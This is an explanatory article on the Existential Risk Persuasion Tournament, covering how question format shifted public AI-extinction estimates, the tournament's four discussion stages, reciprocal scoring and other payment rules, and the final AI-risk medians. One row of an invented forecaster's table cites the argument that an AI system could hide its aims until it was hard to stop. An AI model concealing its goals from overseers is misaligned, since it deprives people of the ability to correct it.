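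| Format | AI extinction by 2100 | Any extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | 5% |
| "1 in X", with ten examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |
| Fall in the median | 600,000 times | 750,000 times |

It isn't certain that the examples taught people what small probabilities mean, or that the second set of answers is better than the first. But Karger thinks most people have little feeling for the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in an interview that she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

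But the second answers look too low. Both groups in the XPT put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 1 in 25,000, and historical data provide more guidance on these risks than on any other in the tournament. The public's estimate for extinction from all causes combined was 1 in 15 million, about 600 times lower. The first answers may have been too high, but the new format produced answers that were far too low, unless the XPT's participants greatly overestimated natural risks.

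The public's median for AI extinction was 40% of its median for all extinction in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the ratio hardly changed. People may be fairly consistent about how AI compares with other risks while having very little sense of the total risk. If the same is true of experts, the XPT's rankings of risks are more trustworthy than its absolute numbers.

### Examples or odds?

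The second survey changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the odds lowered the estimates. Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One expected odds to have a strong effect even with few examples, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so "1 in" suggests something rare. This commenter added that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction risk while 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal, so someone who wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" would choose a much smaller number when answering in odds.

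Another commenter thought the examples mattered more than the format and proposed a test with two groups. One would see rare events in percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and the other would see odds for fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The examples would be responsible if only the percentage group gave tiny estimates, and the format would be responsible if only the odds group did. But both groups might give lower estimates, so it would be better to have four groups and test percentages and odds, each with and without the rare examples.

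FRI's follow-up supports the second commenter. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger said this could mean that they were badly calibrated, or that they only wanted to convey that the risk was very low. Either way, the list largely determines what these people answer. The follow-up doesn't show how much using odds alone would change the answers.

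Asking the same people twice may also have affected their answers. Respondents who had just answered 2% and then saw the question again with a list of rare events could easily have taken this as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning deaths, Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. This is weak evidence because it is one guess about an easier subject. Rodriguez could reason about whether stings kill more people than lightning does, a kind of comparison that isn't available for AI extinction.

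### Would experts have changed their answers as much?

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, FRI had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee said that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that the size of the effect had surprised them all. The employee expected it to be smaller among the XPT's participants, because the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were practiced with probabilities.

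The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose odds and examples lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000. The median superforecaster's 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000, and the median AI expert's 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. Both groups would then seem almost unconcerned, and they would nearly agree. These reductions are hypothetical, but they show that using the same format for both groups gives a fair comparison only if both respond to it in the same way.

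Percentages don't seem to have limited the XPT's participants to answers between 1% and 99%. The median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and the experts also gave very small numbers for natural disasters. A 600,000-fold shift therefore seems very unlikely for them, though a tenfold one would be enough to change many of the conclusions that people draw from the XPT. But percentages also let some participants answer exactly 0%, which may mean "impossible" or just "too small to bother with". A "1 in X" format would have forced them to choose a nonzero number.

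Researchers can't check forecasts of extinction, so they can instead test ways of asking on rare events with known frequencies. Pavel Atanasov, one of the XPT's three planners, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Karger said that after a few hundred responses, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but that it was too early to know whether the result would hold up.

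A method that works for lightning may not work for AI, where there is no past frequency to learn from. Karger suggests approaching the harder cases gradually, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past data still help with that question, but forecasters also have to consider how technology might change the risk. For now, Karger advises people who use the XPT's forecasts in their own models to widen the range of uncertainty. The organizers of another tournament could randomly assign half the experts and half the superforecasters to answer in odds from the start.

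## The four stages: alone, with peers, in mixed teams, across teams

Participants could answer the main questions four times between June and October 2022, and each time they had seen more of what other people thought. Repeating the questions let the organizers record what people believed before any argument, and then whether talking to similar or different people changed those beliefs. The public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, had told applicants that they would work in teams on explanations meant to change other people's minds.

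### How the stages ran

In the first stage, participants forecast alone and couldn't see anyone else's forecasts. One remembered getting the opening email on 15 June. Participants read the definitions and background text, gave their probabilities and wrote a rationale for each. These initial forecasts are the best data for a reader who wants many separate opinions, because once people have read one another's reasoning, a hundred similar forecasts may rest on a few arguments. Even these forecasts were not fully independent, though, because the background text included earlier estimates by Ord and others.

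The organizers then put superforecasters in online teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. Teammates read each other's forecasts and rationales, commented on them and revised their own. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some also took on a few more questions. One participant called this stage the discussion and wiki round.

This stage shows how much people change their forecasts after talking only to their peers. If the experts had talked each other into higher estimates at this stage, the tournament itself would have created part of the gap between the groups. Only 40% of the experts specialized in AI, so AI specialists mostly talked to people from other fields, and the stage can't show what a team of AI specialists would have concluded.

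In the third stage, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Clancy notes that participants still submitted individual forecasts. A superforecaster who put a risk at 0.1% could now ask an expert who put it at 10% for reasons, and both could win prizes for good explanations. The change in forecasts during this stage measures the effect of talking with the other group after participants had already talked with their own.

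The merged teams were probably less balanced than planned. Among participants who finished all four stages, superforecasters outnumbered experts by almost two to one. One participant remembered a team of about a dozen people. A merged team of that size with the same mix as the finishers would have ended with about eight superforecasters and four experts, of whom only one or two specialized in AI.

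In the last stage, participants looked at other teams' forecasts and discussions and could update once more. The merged teams had worked separately until then, so a researcher can treat them as several runs of the same experiment. If they started from similar forecasts and ended far apart, the result depended heavily on who was in each team. This comparison has to use the forecasts from the end of the third stage.

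The Forecasting Research Institute stopped accepting forecasts on 31 October, almost 20 weeks after the opening email, so the tournament ran longer than announced in the public call.

Karger thought that participants had written more than five million words, about 30,000 each, and that roughly a million of the total were about AI risk. At 250 words a minute, reading the AI material alone would take about 67 hours. Clancy reports that participants typically spent "dozens of hours" on the whole tournament, so hardly anyone can have read more than a fraction of what other teams wrote about AI. The organizers couldn't easily digest it either. Research assistants and analysts summarized the debates, and Karger warns that the published arguments reflect how these summarizers understood them.

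### One invented forecast

Dana is an invented superforecaster answering the question about AI extinction by 2100. All the numbers and arguments in this table are made up.

| Stage | What Dana has just read | Dana's forecast | Dana's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | The question and background text | 0.3% | AI would have to reach people in very remote places |
| With other superforecasters | Teammates' forecasts, from 0.01% to 2% | 0.2% | Industries adopt new technology slowly |
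| In a mixed team | An AI expert's forecast of 8% | 0.6% | An AI system could hide its aims until it was hard to stop |
| Across teams | Another team's median of 0.3% | 0.4% | People may never give one system that much control |

Dana tripled the forecast after meeting the AI expert, then cut it by a third after reading the other team's argument. A researcher who surveyed Dana only at the start and end would see a small rise, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and might conclude that the expert had hardly affected Dana.

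The written rationales help separate persuasion from conformity. If Dana had tripled the forecast but left the rationale unchanged, we might suspect that Dana had moved towards the expert's number without accepting the expert's argument.

Even four forecasts can't show whether the order of the stages mattered, because everyone worked with their peers before joining a mixed team. By the time Dana met the expert, Dana had spent weeks among people who mostly shared the same doubts, and may have been harder to persuade as a result. One real participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A future tournament could test this by sending a random half of participants straight from their private forecasts into mixed teams.

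### What participants remembered

Some teams barely talked. One participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another, who later withdrew, said that nobody in the second stage, themselves included, managed to start a discussion. Someone who had stayed told this person that most of the best discussions came later. That may be because mixed teams had more to argue about, or because the least interested people had already left.

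One superforecaster recalled little persuasion after their team merged with experts, partly because the team had already raised many possible routes to extinction, including through AI. The same forecaster found some of the rounds redundant. If this experience was common, a shorter tournament could skip the peer stage for some people and lose little, which is another reason to randomize who goes through it.

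The biology expert who went along with others on AI couldn't persuade the superforecasters about synthetic biology, partly because the tournament's policy on information hazards restricted what participants could discuss. The policy was sensible, but it means the superforecasters may not have heard the experts' best case before giving lower forecasts on biology. The policy may have restricted arguments about AI less, although some of them also involve engineered pathogens.

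### Comments instead of calls

The teams communicated through written comments that people could post at any time. This suited 169 people with other jobs and left the researchers a full record, but it was slow. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remembered waiting over a week for replies. At that pace, the nearly three months of team discussion would leave time for about a dozen replies in an exchange.

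Damien Laird, another participant, had enjoyed many conversations in which both people changed their views, but wasn't sure any had happened in a comment thread. During the tournament, Laird kept wanting to set up a chat server and calls to discuss the disagreements in depth, but accepted that calls would be hard to arrange and harder for researchers to analyze than written comments. Transcription software has since made calls much easier to analyze. A future study could keep the written format for most teams and give a few randomly chosen teams a weekly call.

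The organizers took much of the four-stage design from the Delphi method, in which experts forecast separately, receive feedback on the group's answers and forecast again. The OTexts textbook chapter *The Delphi method* recommends using 5 to 20 experts and keeping them anonymous throughout so that social pressure doesn't influence them. XPT participants, by contrast, were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw each other's forecasts and rationales earlier than in many Delphi studies.

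Karger and his coauthors later wrote, in a passage of the journal article quoted in *Deep Analysis*, that this choice "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private and when they have not committed themselves publicly. They suggest making forecasts anonymous in all four stages next time.

This is compatible with the complaint that teammates were just a list of mostly anonymous usernames, because a username can hide someone's name and career while still showing that they have defended a 5% forecast for two months. Teammates in the XPT may have been too unfamiliar to trust each other but visible enough to feel awkward about backing down. One remedy would be to let people discuss under their real names and submit their revised forecasts privately.

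### Too many questions and no moderator

Participants had little time to discuss each of the 59 questions. One recalled a pace of 90 minutes per forecast. At that rate, 15 assigned questions would take more than 22 hours, about half the time requested in the public call, not counting time spent reading teammates' comments.

Yet the superforecaster who complained that persuasion was spread too thinly also felt that discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Both can be true if people run out of things to say before they find out why they disagree.

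The same superforecaster had one clear success. A teammate doubted that AI would become very powerful because nobody seemed to know how a machine could understand cause and effect. The superforecaster pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical tools for reasoning about causes, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. The exchange worked because the teammate had named a specific obstacle. The superforecaster thought the teammate probably had other such objections but never got around to describing them.

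A moderator could have asked everyone at the start what would have to be true for them to multiply their forecast by ten, but the XPT had no moderators. Moderators cost money, and the organizers would have needed several for so many teams. Moderators may also steer people towards their own views, though giving them all the same short list of questions to ask would limit this.

People on both sides of the AI debate asked for more focus, which makes this criticism of the format harder to dismiss than either side's opinion of the other's knowledge. The superforecaster above thought others were underestimating AI. Another participant thought most people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning, but agreed that the tournament's online platform wasn't built for exploring a particular disagreement in depth. This participant said the problem mattered less on topics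 where people differed only by degree.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a narrower design that FRI tried next. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to discuss only that subject. Karger estimates that they spent 50 to 100 hours each and says that they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but the two sides still changed their views very little. FRI had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so this was a harder test than an ordinary XPT team faced. Still, the result suggests that better-organized discussion in the XPT would have done more to clarify the disagreement than to end it.

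### No group that worked alone

Every participant in the XPT was supposed to discuss the questions with others. No comparison group forecast in June and again in October without discussion, so the organizers can't tell how much of any change came from the teams. Participants also reconsidered their forecasts, read more and followed the news. In August 2022, for example, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Someone who raised their AI forecast that autumn might have been reacting to its release rather than to a teammate.

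Tetlock knew the value of such a group from the Good Judgment Project, where he and his colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and without training. The project's best methods of combining forecasts beat that group's simple average by 60%. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, but random assignment gave the researchers a fair baseline.

The XPT had no comparison group that worked alone throughout, which makes cases like Dana's hard to interpret. Suppose that a group of similar superforecasters had worked alone from June to October and that their typical forecast had also risen from 0.3% to 0.4%. The average effect of discussion could then be zero, even if Dana sincerely credited the AI expert. Unchanged forecasts are also hard to interpret, because discussion might have lowered them while the news raised them, although the two effects would have to cancel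 almost exactly.

Keeping some participants out of the teams for comparison would have left few AI experts in them. An even split of the 32 experts would have put 16 in teams, and at the experts' dropout rate only about eight would have remained. The organizers could more easily have kept out 20 of the 89 superforecasters, few of whom dropped out. For the experts, they could have paid some of the several hundred people who expressed interest but did not take part to forecast alone in June and again in October. Those people would have been less expert on average, but their answers would have given some idea of how much forecasts change with time and news alone.

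## Paying for accuracy when the outcome is decades away

A forecasting tournament normally pays people once everyone knows what happened. That was impossible for the XPT's most important questions. Most of the people who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 will be dead before the outcome is known. Even if their heirs could collect, at 3% annual interest a promise of $1,000 in 2100 was worth only about $100 in 2022. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said it is very hard to get people to care about earning $10 for being right about 2100.

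Extinction creates another problem, which would remain even if forecasters were perfectly patient. Nobody can collect a payment after humanity has died out, so forecasters get paid only in futures where people survive, and in those futures the most accurate answer was 0%. A payment that depends on the outcome therefore rewards people for answering 0%, whatever they believe. The same problem affects forecasts of extinction by 2030, although someone who believes the chance is one in a million would gain very little by answering 0% instead.

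For nearer questions, the organizers paid participants according to how well their forecasts matched what happened. For dates after 2030, they paid for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. They also gave cash prizes for the comments and rationales that teammates voted most useful.

### Scoring against outcomes

The organizers set aside part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. According to Karger, they used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is one such rule. Suppose that Dana, the invented superforecaster, thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If Dana reports a probability of $r$, the average penalty is

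$$0.2(1-r)^2+0.8r^2=0.16+(r-0.2)^2.$$

The last term disappears only if Dana reports exactly 20%. Not every reasonable-looking formula works this way. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, Dana would do best by reporting 0%:

| Dana's report | Average squared gap | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
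| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A proper scoring rule can still reward dishonest forecasts when organizers turn scores into money. Sempere and Lawsen, who studied the incentives on several forecasting platforms, point out that prizes for the top few places tempt people to distort their forecasts. Suppose 100 people honestly report 20% on a single question, and the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize. If Dana also reports 20%, she will share the prize with the others. If she reports 0%, she has an 80% chance of winning it alone. Paying the same amount for each point of accuracy avoids this, though it costs more if many people do well.

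The delay also weakened the incentive. Participants working in the summer of 2022 would wait about two years for one bonus and eight for the other, and could not know how much either would be worth to them by then.

### Prizes for explanations

Accuracy contests also discourage people from sharing information, according to Sempere and Lawsen. A forecaster who has found a good argument can keep it private and beat the others. The XPT's prizes for useful comments and rationales gave participants a reason to share what they knew. The organizers could also pay these prizes without waiting for 2100.

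But votes measure whether teammates found an explanation useful, not whether it made their forecasts more accurate. Votes work for distant questions, unlike the planners' original formula, but people may vote for a well-written version of what they already think. Superforecasters probably outnumbered experts in most mixed teams by the end, so a skeptical rationale about AI had more potential supporters than a worried one. A future tournament could reduce this bias by counting only votes from people whose own forecasts were far from the author's.

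### Predicting other people's forecasts

For distant questions, the organizers based their payments on a method that *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed. In reciprocal scoring, skilled forecasters work in two separate teams, and each person earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other team's median.

The idea behind reciprocal scoring goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Keynes meant this as a warning, because readers can win without considering which faces are prettiest. Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to make this kind of contest useful by carefully choosing whose answers the players must predict.

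In the 2021 version of the method, each person gives one forecast, which serves as both their own view and their prediction of the other team's median. The XPT instead asked participants for three answers to each long-run question about existential risk. They gave their own forecast, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. Accuracy could earn them money on the two predictions, but not on their own forecast.

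FRI's report mainly uses the unpaid forecasts, as Karger explained in the episode by Rodriguez and Harris. The best-known medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, therefore come from answers that carried no direct reward for accuracy. Participants had no financial reason to misreport their views in these answers, and the medians are easier to compare with earlier surveys, which also just asked experts what they thought. But calling them "incentivized forecasts" is misleading without explaining that the incentive applied to a different answer.

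Here is how the scoring might work for Dana, using invented numbers and illustrative formulas that aren't the XPT's. Dana's own forecast of 0.4% doesn't affect the score.

| Group | Dana's prediction | Actual median | Squared error | Squared error of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.000004 | 0.26 |
| Experts | 5% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.26 |

Dana was wrong by the same factor both times, but ordinary squared error penalizes the mistake about the experts 100 times as much because the experts' numbers are larger. Squared error on the logarithms penalizes both mistakes equally.

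### Telling 0.1% from 0.4%

This difference between the formulas matters because the disagreement about AI was largely about small probabilities. Suppose a group's median is 0.4% and someone predicts 0.1%, giving a squared error of 0.003², or 0.000009. If the organizers deducted $1,000 times the squared error from a bonus, this mistake would cost less than one cent. Predicting 10% when the median is 40% is wrong by the same factor but would cost $90. A participant who wanted to maximize their pay would put little effort into predicting the rare events that the tournament was about.

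The Brier score has the same weakness. Even if the event happens, the scores for forecasts of 0.1% and 0.4% differ by only 0.006.

Karger and colleagues preferred the logarithmic score for this reason. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9 and one of 0.4% scores −5.5, a large difference. A forecast of 0% scores minus infinity, which the forecaster can't make up for on other questions. The planners thought this was a sensible warning for people judging existential risks.

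For extinction, the logarithmic score separates the two forecasts well only if humanity dies out, and then nobody can be paid. If humanity survives, the forecasts score −0.001 and −0.004. Logarithms are more useful in reciprocal scoring, because the other group's median is available straight away and is itself a small probability. The organizers would still need a rule for answers of exactly 0%, such as treating every answer below one in a billion as one in a billion.

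The formula also affects what an unsure forecaster should predict. Suppose Dana thinks the experts' median is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Under squared error, Dana's best prediction is 3%, halfway between them. With logarithms, it is about 2.2%, which differs from both by the same factor.

In the interview, Karger does not give the exact formula for either kind of scoring. The choice of formula does not affect the published medians, because participants were not paid for their own long-run forecasts. It could affect who ranks as a good reciprocal forecaster, so anyone using those rankings should first check how the scoring treated small probabilities.

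### Why honest work might pay best

The case for reciprocal scoring depends on the game-theoretic claim that forecasters who want the prize should work hard and report what they believe. The planners explain this in a technical appendix with an example from the 2021 paper. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They can't see each other's answers, and they win a prize only if all three match.

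An equilibrium is a set of answers in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. This game has three: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. In each case, anyone who switches loses the prize. Zero is especially tempting because it takes no effort and everyone can guess that the others will think of it too. To rule out the two lazier equilibria, Karger and colleagues make four assumptions:

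1. Anna always does the serious work, whatever the others do.
2. Bob and Charlie know that at least one player is like this, though they needn't know who.
3. The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
4. Everyone expects people who do the serious work to reach the same answer.

Bob can no longer win by answering 0, because Anna will never say 0. Bob and Charlie's only chance is to do the same work as Anna.

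This argument works for any number of players, as long as one mismatch loses everyone the prize. But the rule for real tournaments is less strict, since pay depends on the distance from the other team's median, and one honest player like Anna is not enough to prevent the lazy equilibrium. If 49 of the 50 people on the other team answer 0, their median is 0 however hard Anna works, and the best way to match it is to answer 0 as well. The lazy equilibrium disappears only if people expect most of the other team to work honestly.

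The fourth assumption is also doubtful for AI. Many of the XPT's participants worked on the question for months, and the medians for AI extinction still differed by a factor of eight.

Karger and colleagues offer a second model, in which people care about the truth as well as the prize. Let $\theta$ be the best possible forecast, $f$ the forecast that someone submits and $\bar f$ the average of everyone's forecasts. The forecaster tries to maximize

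$$U=-\alpha(f-\theta)^2-\pi(f-\bar f)^2-C(e).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, $\pi$ is the size of the prize and $C(e)$ is the cost of making an effort $e$. Each forecaster gets an estimate of $\theta$ that may be too high or too low but is right on average, and more effort makes it more precise. The best forecast to submit is then

$$f=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}E[\theta]+\frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}E[\bar f],$$

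where $E$ means the forecaster's own expectation. If everyone else's estimates are also right on average, my best guess about the truth is also my best guess about what the others will say. The two terms are equal, and I should report what I believe. A larger prize makes me work harder, because a more precise estimate will probably be closer both to the truth and to the others' average.

Caring about the truth also removes the lazy equilibrium in this model. If everyone else answered 0, I would still raise my answer a little towards my own estimate. Everyone else would do the same, so the average would rise. The higher average would give us all a reason to raise our answers again, and this would continue until the average reached the truth.

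But the result depends on forecasters trusting the other team. Suppose Dana believes that a risk is 0.4%, expects the other team to average 3% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Dana's best answer is 0.25 × 0.4% + 0.75 × 3%, or 2.35%. A larger prize would push that answer closer to 3%, so paying forecasters more makes their reports less honest when they think the other team is biased.

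### The plan's safeguards and the XPT

The planners knew that forecasters might, for example, decide that the "crazy China hawks" on the other team were obsessed with biological war and submit the number they expected from them. Their remedy was to use only forecasters with strong records and assign them to the two teams at random. Neither team would then have a known bias for the other to copy, and each would have reason to expect careful work from the other.

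They saw three other ways in which people might depart from honest work. The XPT adopted some of their remedies, but its design differed a good deal from the ideal:

| Danger | Remedy in the plan | The XPT |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters expect the other team to be biased | Random teams of people with strong records | Participants predicted two groups with different backgrounds and views |
| Someone knows a fact that the other team doesn't | Teams of about 50 who share information freely | Teams of about a dozen, as one participant remembered |
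| People guess instead of working | Required contributions and contests for good rationales | Prizes for rationales, but fewer required posts in later stages, as one participant remembered |
| Friends on different teams agree on their answers | Anonymous membership, monitoring and more than two teams | Several teams with mostly anonymous usernames, who later read each other's forecasts |

Larger teams can help with the problem of private information. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in an obscure language, and each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. With 50 people on that team, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use the article. With 12 people, the chance is 28%. But even on a large team, whoever finds the article must convince most of their teammates, because one changed forecast hardly moves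 the median.

The first row of the table is the most serious departure from the plan. The XPT's organizers sorted people by background, and anyone following the debate could guess that AI experts would be more worried than superforecasters. Many of the experts also had no forecasting record. Under the original one-answer version, a skeptical superforecaster predicting the experts' forecasts would have had to choose between reporting their own belief and giving the answer more likely to earn them money. The organizers had good reason to ask for three separate answers, since this avoided the conflict. But the game-theoretic argument for honest effort therefore does not apply to the forecasts that FRI mainly reports. For those forecasts, the organizers relied on participants' interest in the subject, their reputation with teammates and the hope that work on the paid predictions would also improve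 the unpaid ones.

The original method also keeps the two teams apart, but the XPT's mixed teams let superforecasters and experts see each other's forecasts. Participants who revised their predictions after joining a mixed team could rely partly on the forecasts they had seen.

### The 2021 experiments

Karger and colleagues ran two studies before the XPT. The first tested whether people paid to predict other forecasters' answers would be as accurate as people paid to predict events. On 4 and 5 June 2021, 1,479 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers removed 195 people who had failed basic checks, finished too quickly or given impossible answers.

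The researchers randomly assigned the remaining 1,284 participants to three groups. In the first group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would win $100. In the second, the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters would win $100. In the control group, five people would win $100 by lottery. Everyone also received $5 for taking part. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

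The researchers measured each person's error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so that lower numbers mean greater accuracy:

| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
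| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, which used people's central forecasts, the two paid groups did almost equally well, and both did better than the control group. They spent about 41 and 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the control group. An earlier, smaller study had also found no significant difference between the two kinds of payment. Together, these results are good evidence that paying people to predict skilled forecasters' answers can motivate them about as well as paying them to predict events, at least on short-run questions.

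Paying for accuracy helped only modestly, though. The medians of the reciprocal and control groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, and their simple averages differed by 0.12.

On the second measure, which used a range of five forecasts per question, the people paid for outcomes did slightly but significantly better than the reciprocal group. The scoring formula may partly explain this result. The researchers added up the squared distances between all five forecasts and the outcome, which rewards people for giving a range that is too narrow. Someone who thinks a number could be anywhere from 0 to 100 would get a better average score by putting all five forecasts near 50 than by spreading them out to reflect that uncertainty. The group paid for outcomes did give narrower ranges on most questions. A repeat of the experiment would do better to use a scoring rule designed for ranges.

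The bigger limitation is that the study had ordinary people predict an elite panel's forecasts, rather than having two teams predict each other's. The instructions also told the ordinary people that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, which gave them a direct incentive to be accurate. Neither side can have that incentive on a question about 2100.

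The second study came closer to the full method. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also predicted the toll if the government immediately introduced any one of 11 policies or either of two combinations of policies. Reciprocal scoring suited these questions because nobody would ever learn the effect of a policy that the government hadn't adopted. The study lasted two weeks, and forecasters worked alone for the first four days. Their bonus depended on how close they came to the other team's medians.

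The teams had no contact but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Both expected the greatest benefit from a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The combined forecast was that these measures together would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020, and that a $20 billion vaccine prize would save almost none that year.

The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts of total deaths were too low. They expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and there were just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 and gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but about 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Their rankings of policies could still be right. Sharma and colleagues later found, as the forecasters had, that banning large gatherings was among the less effective measures. But several other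 studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

After the study, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports had differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average. All seven said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four had thought the other team might be biased. So even among elite forecasters on randomly comparable teams, more than a third of respondents sometimes tried to match others' opinions instead of reporting their own.

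### Does the method reward truth or opinion?

The main objection, which Rodriguez raised in the interview, is that the method seems to assume the people being predicted are right. Karger agreed that everything depends on who they are. You might just say 50% if you had to predict what a random person in New York thinks about a complicated subject, but to predict a group of accurate forecasters, you need to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. That is much closer to forecasting the event itself. Karger cited the first experiment as evidence that the method works in practice.

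The case for reciprocal scoring is strong on questions where skilled forecasters have a record of being right, but much weaker on AI extinction. XPT participants predicted both the superforecasters' median and the experts' median. A participant who privately put the risk at 22% and another who put it at 0.01% could both earn a perfect reciprocal score by predicting medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Their scores would measure how well they understood the two groups, not which of them had the better view of AI.

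The XPT's short-run results give some support to Karger's side. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. Someone who tries to predict the median is therefore aiming at a target more accurate than most individual forecasts, perhaps including their own.

The median can still be badly wrong, and reciprocal scoring does not reward a forecaster who notices. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the XPT's experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who had expected this would have earned the most by hiding that belief and predicting the groups' low numbers. The XPT scored this question against the outcome, so that forecaster could earn a reward for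 being right, which was not possible on questions about 2100.

In their plan, Karger and colleagues called reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and said that such measures should gain credibility only by proving useful, for instance by reducing random variation in forecasts or by predicting events that researchers can check. They also offered the guess that reciprocal predictions would lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary forecasts as the time horizon lengthened, because people who know they will get a score within days have more reason to be careful.

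Some later evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, so the score is a plausible way to find good forecasters before outcomes are known. Nobody has shown the same for long-run questions, which matters because high scorers in the XPT also gave lower estimates of AI risk.

In the XPT, superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so some of their advantage may simply have come from knowing their colleagues.

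Researchers could run a better test when the 2030 questions resolve, by checking whether participants' reciprocal scores from 2022 predicted their accuracy eight years later. They could do this separately for superforecasters and experts, and for each group whose forecasts participants had to predict. If people who were good at predicting experts' forecasts are also accurate, the score probably reflects more than familiarity with one's own community. The test would still cover only eight years, while the forecasts for 2100 cover 78.

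## The AI-risk estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100

When the tournament closed at the end of October 2022, the median superforecaster gave a roughly 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median AI expert gave 12%. Hadshar lists the final medians for both AI questions:

| Outcome | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
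| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The percentages are cumulative from late 2022, so the experts' 12% for 2100 includes their 5% for 2050. The two outcomes also overlap, so nearly all of the experts' 3% is part of their 12%. Expressed as odds, 0.0001% is 1 in a million, 0.02% is 1 in 5,000 and 0.38% is about 1 in 260.

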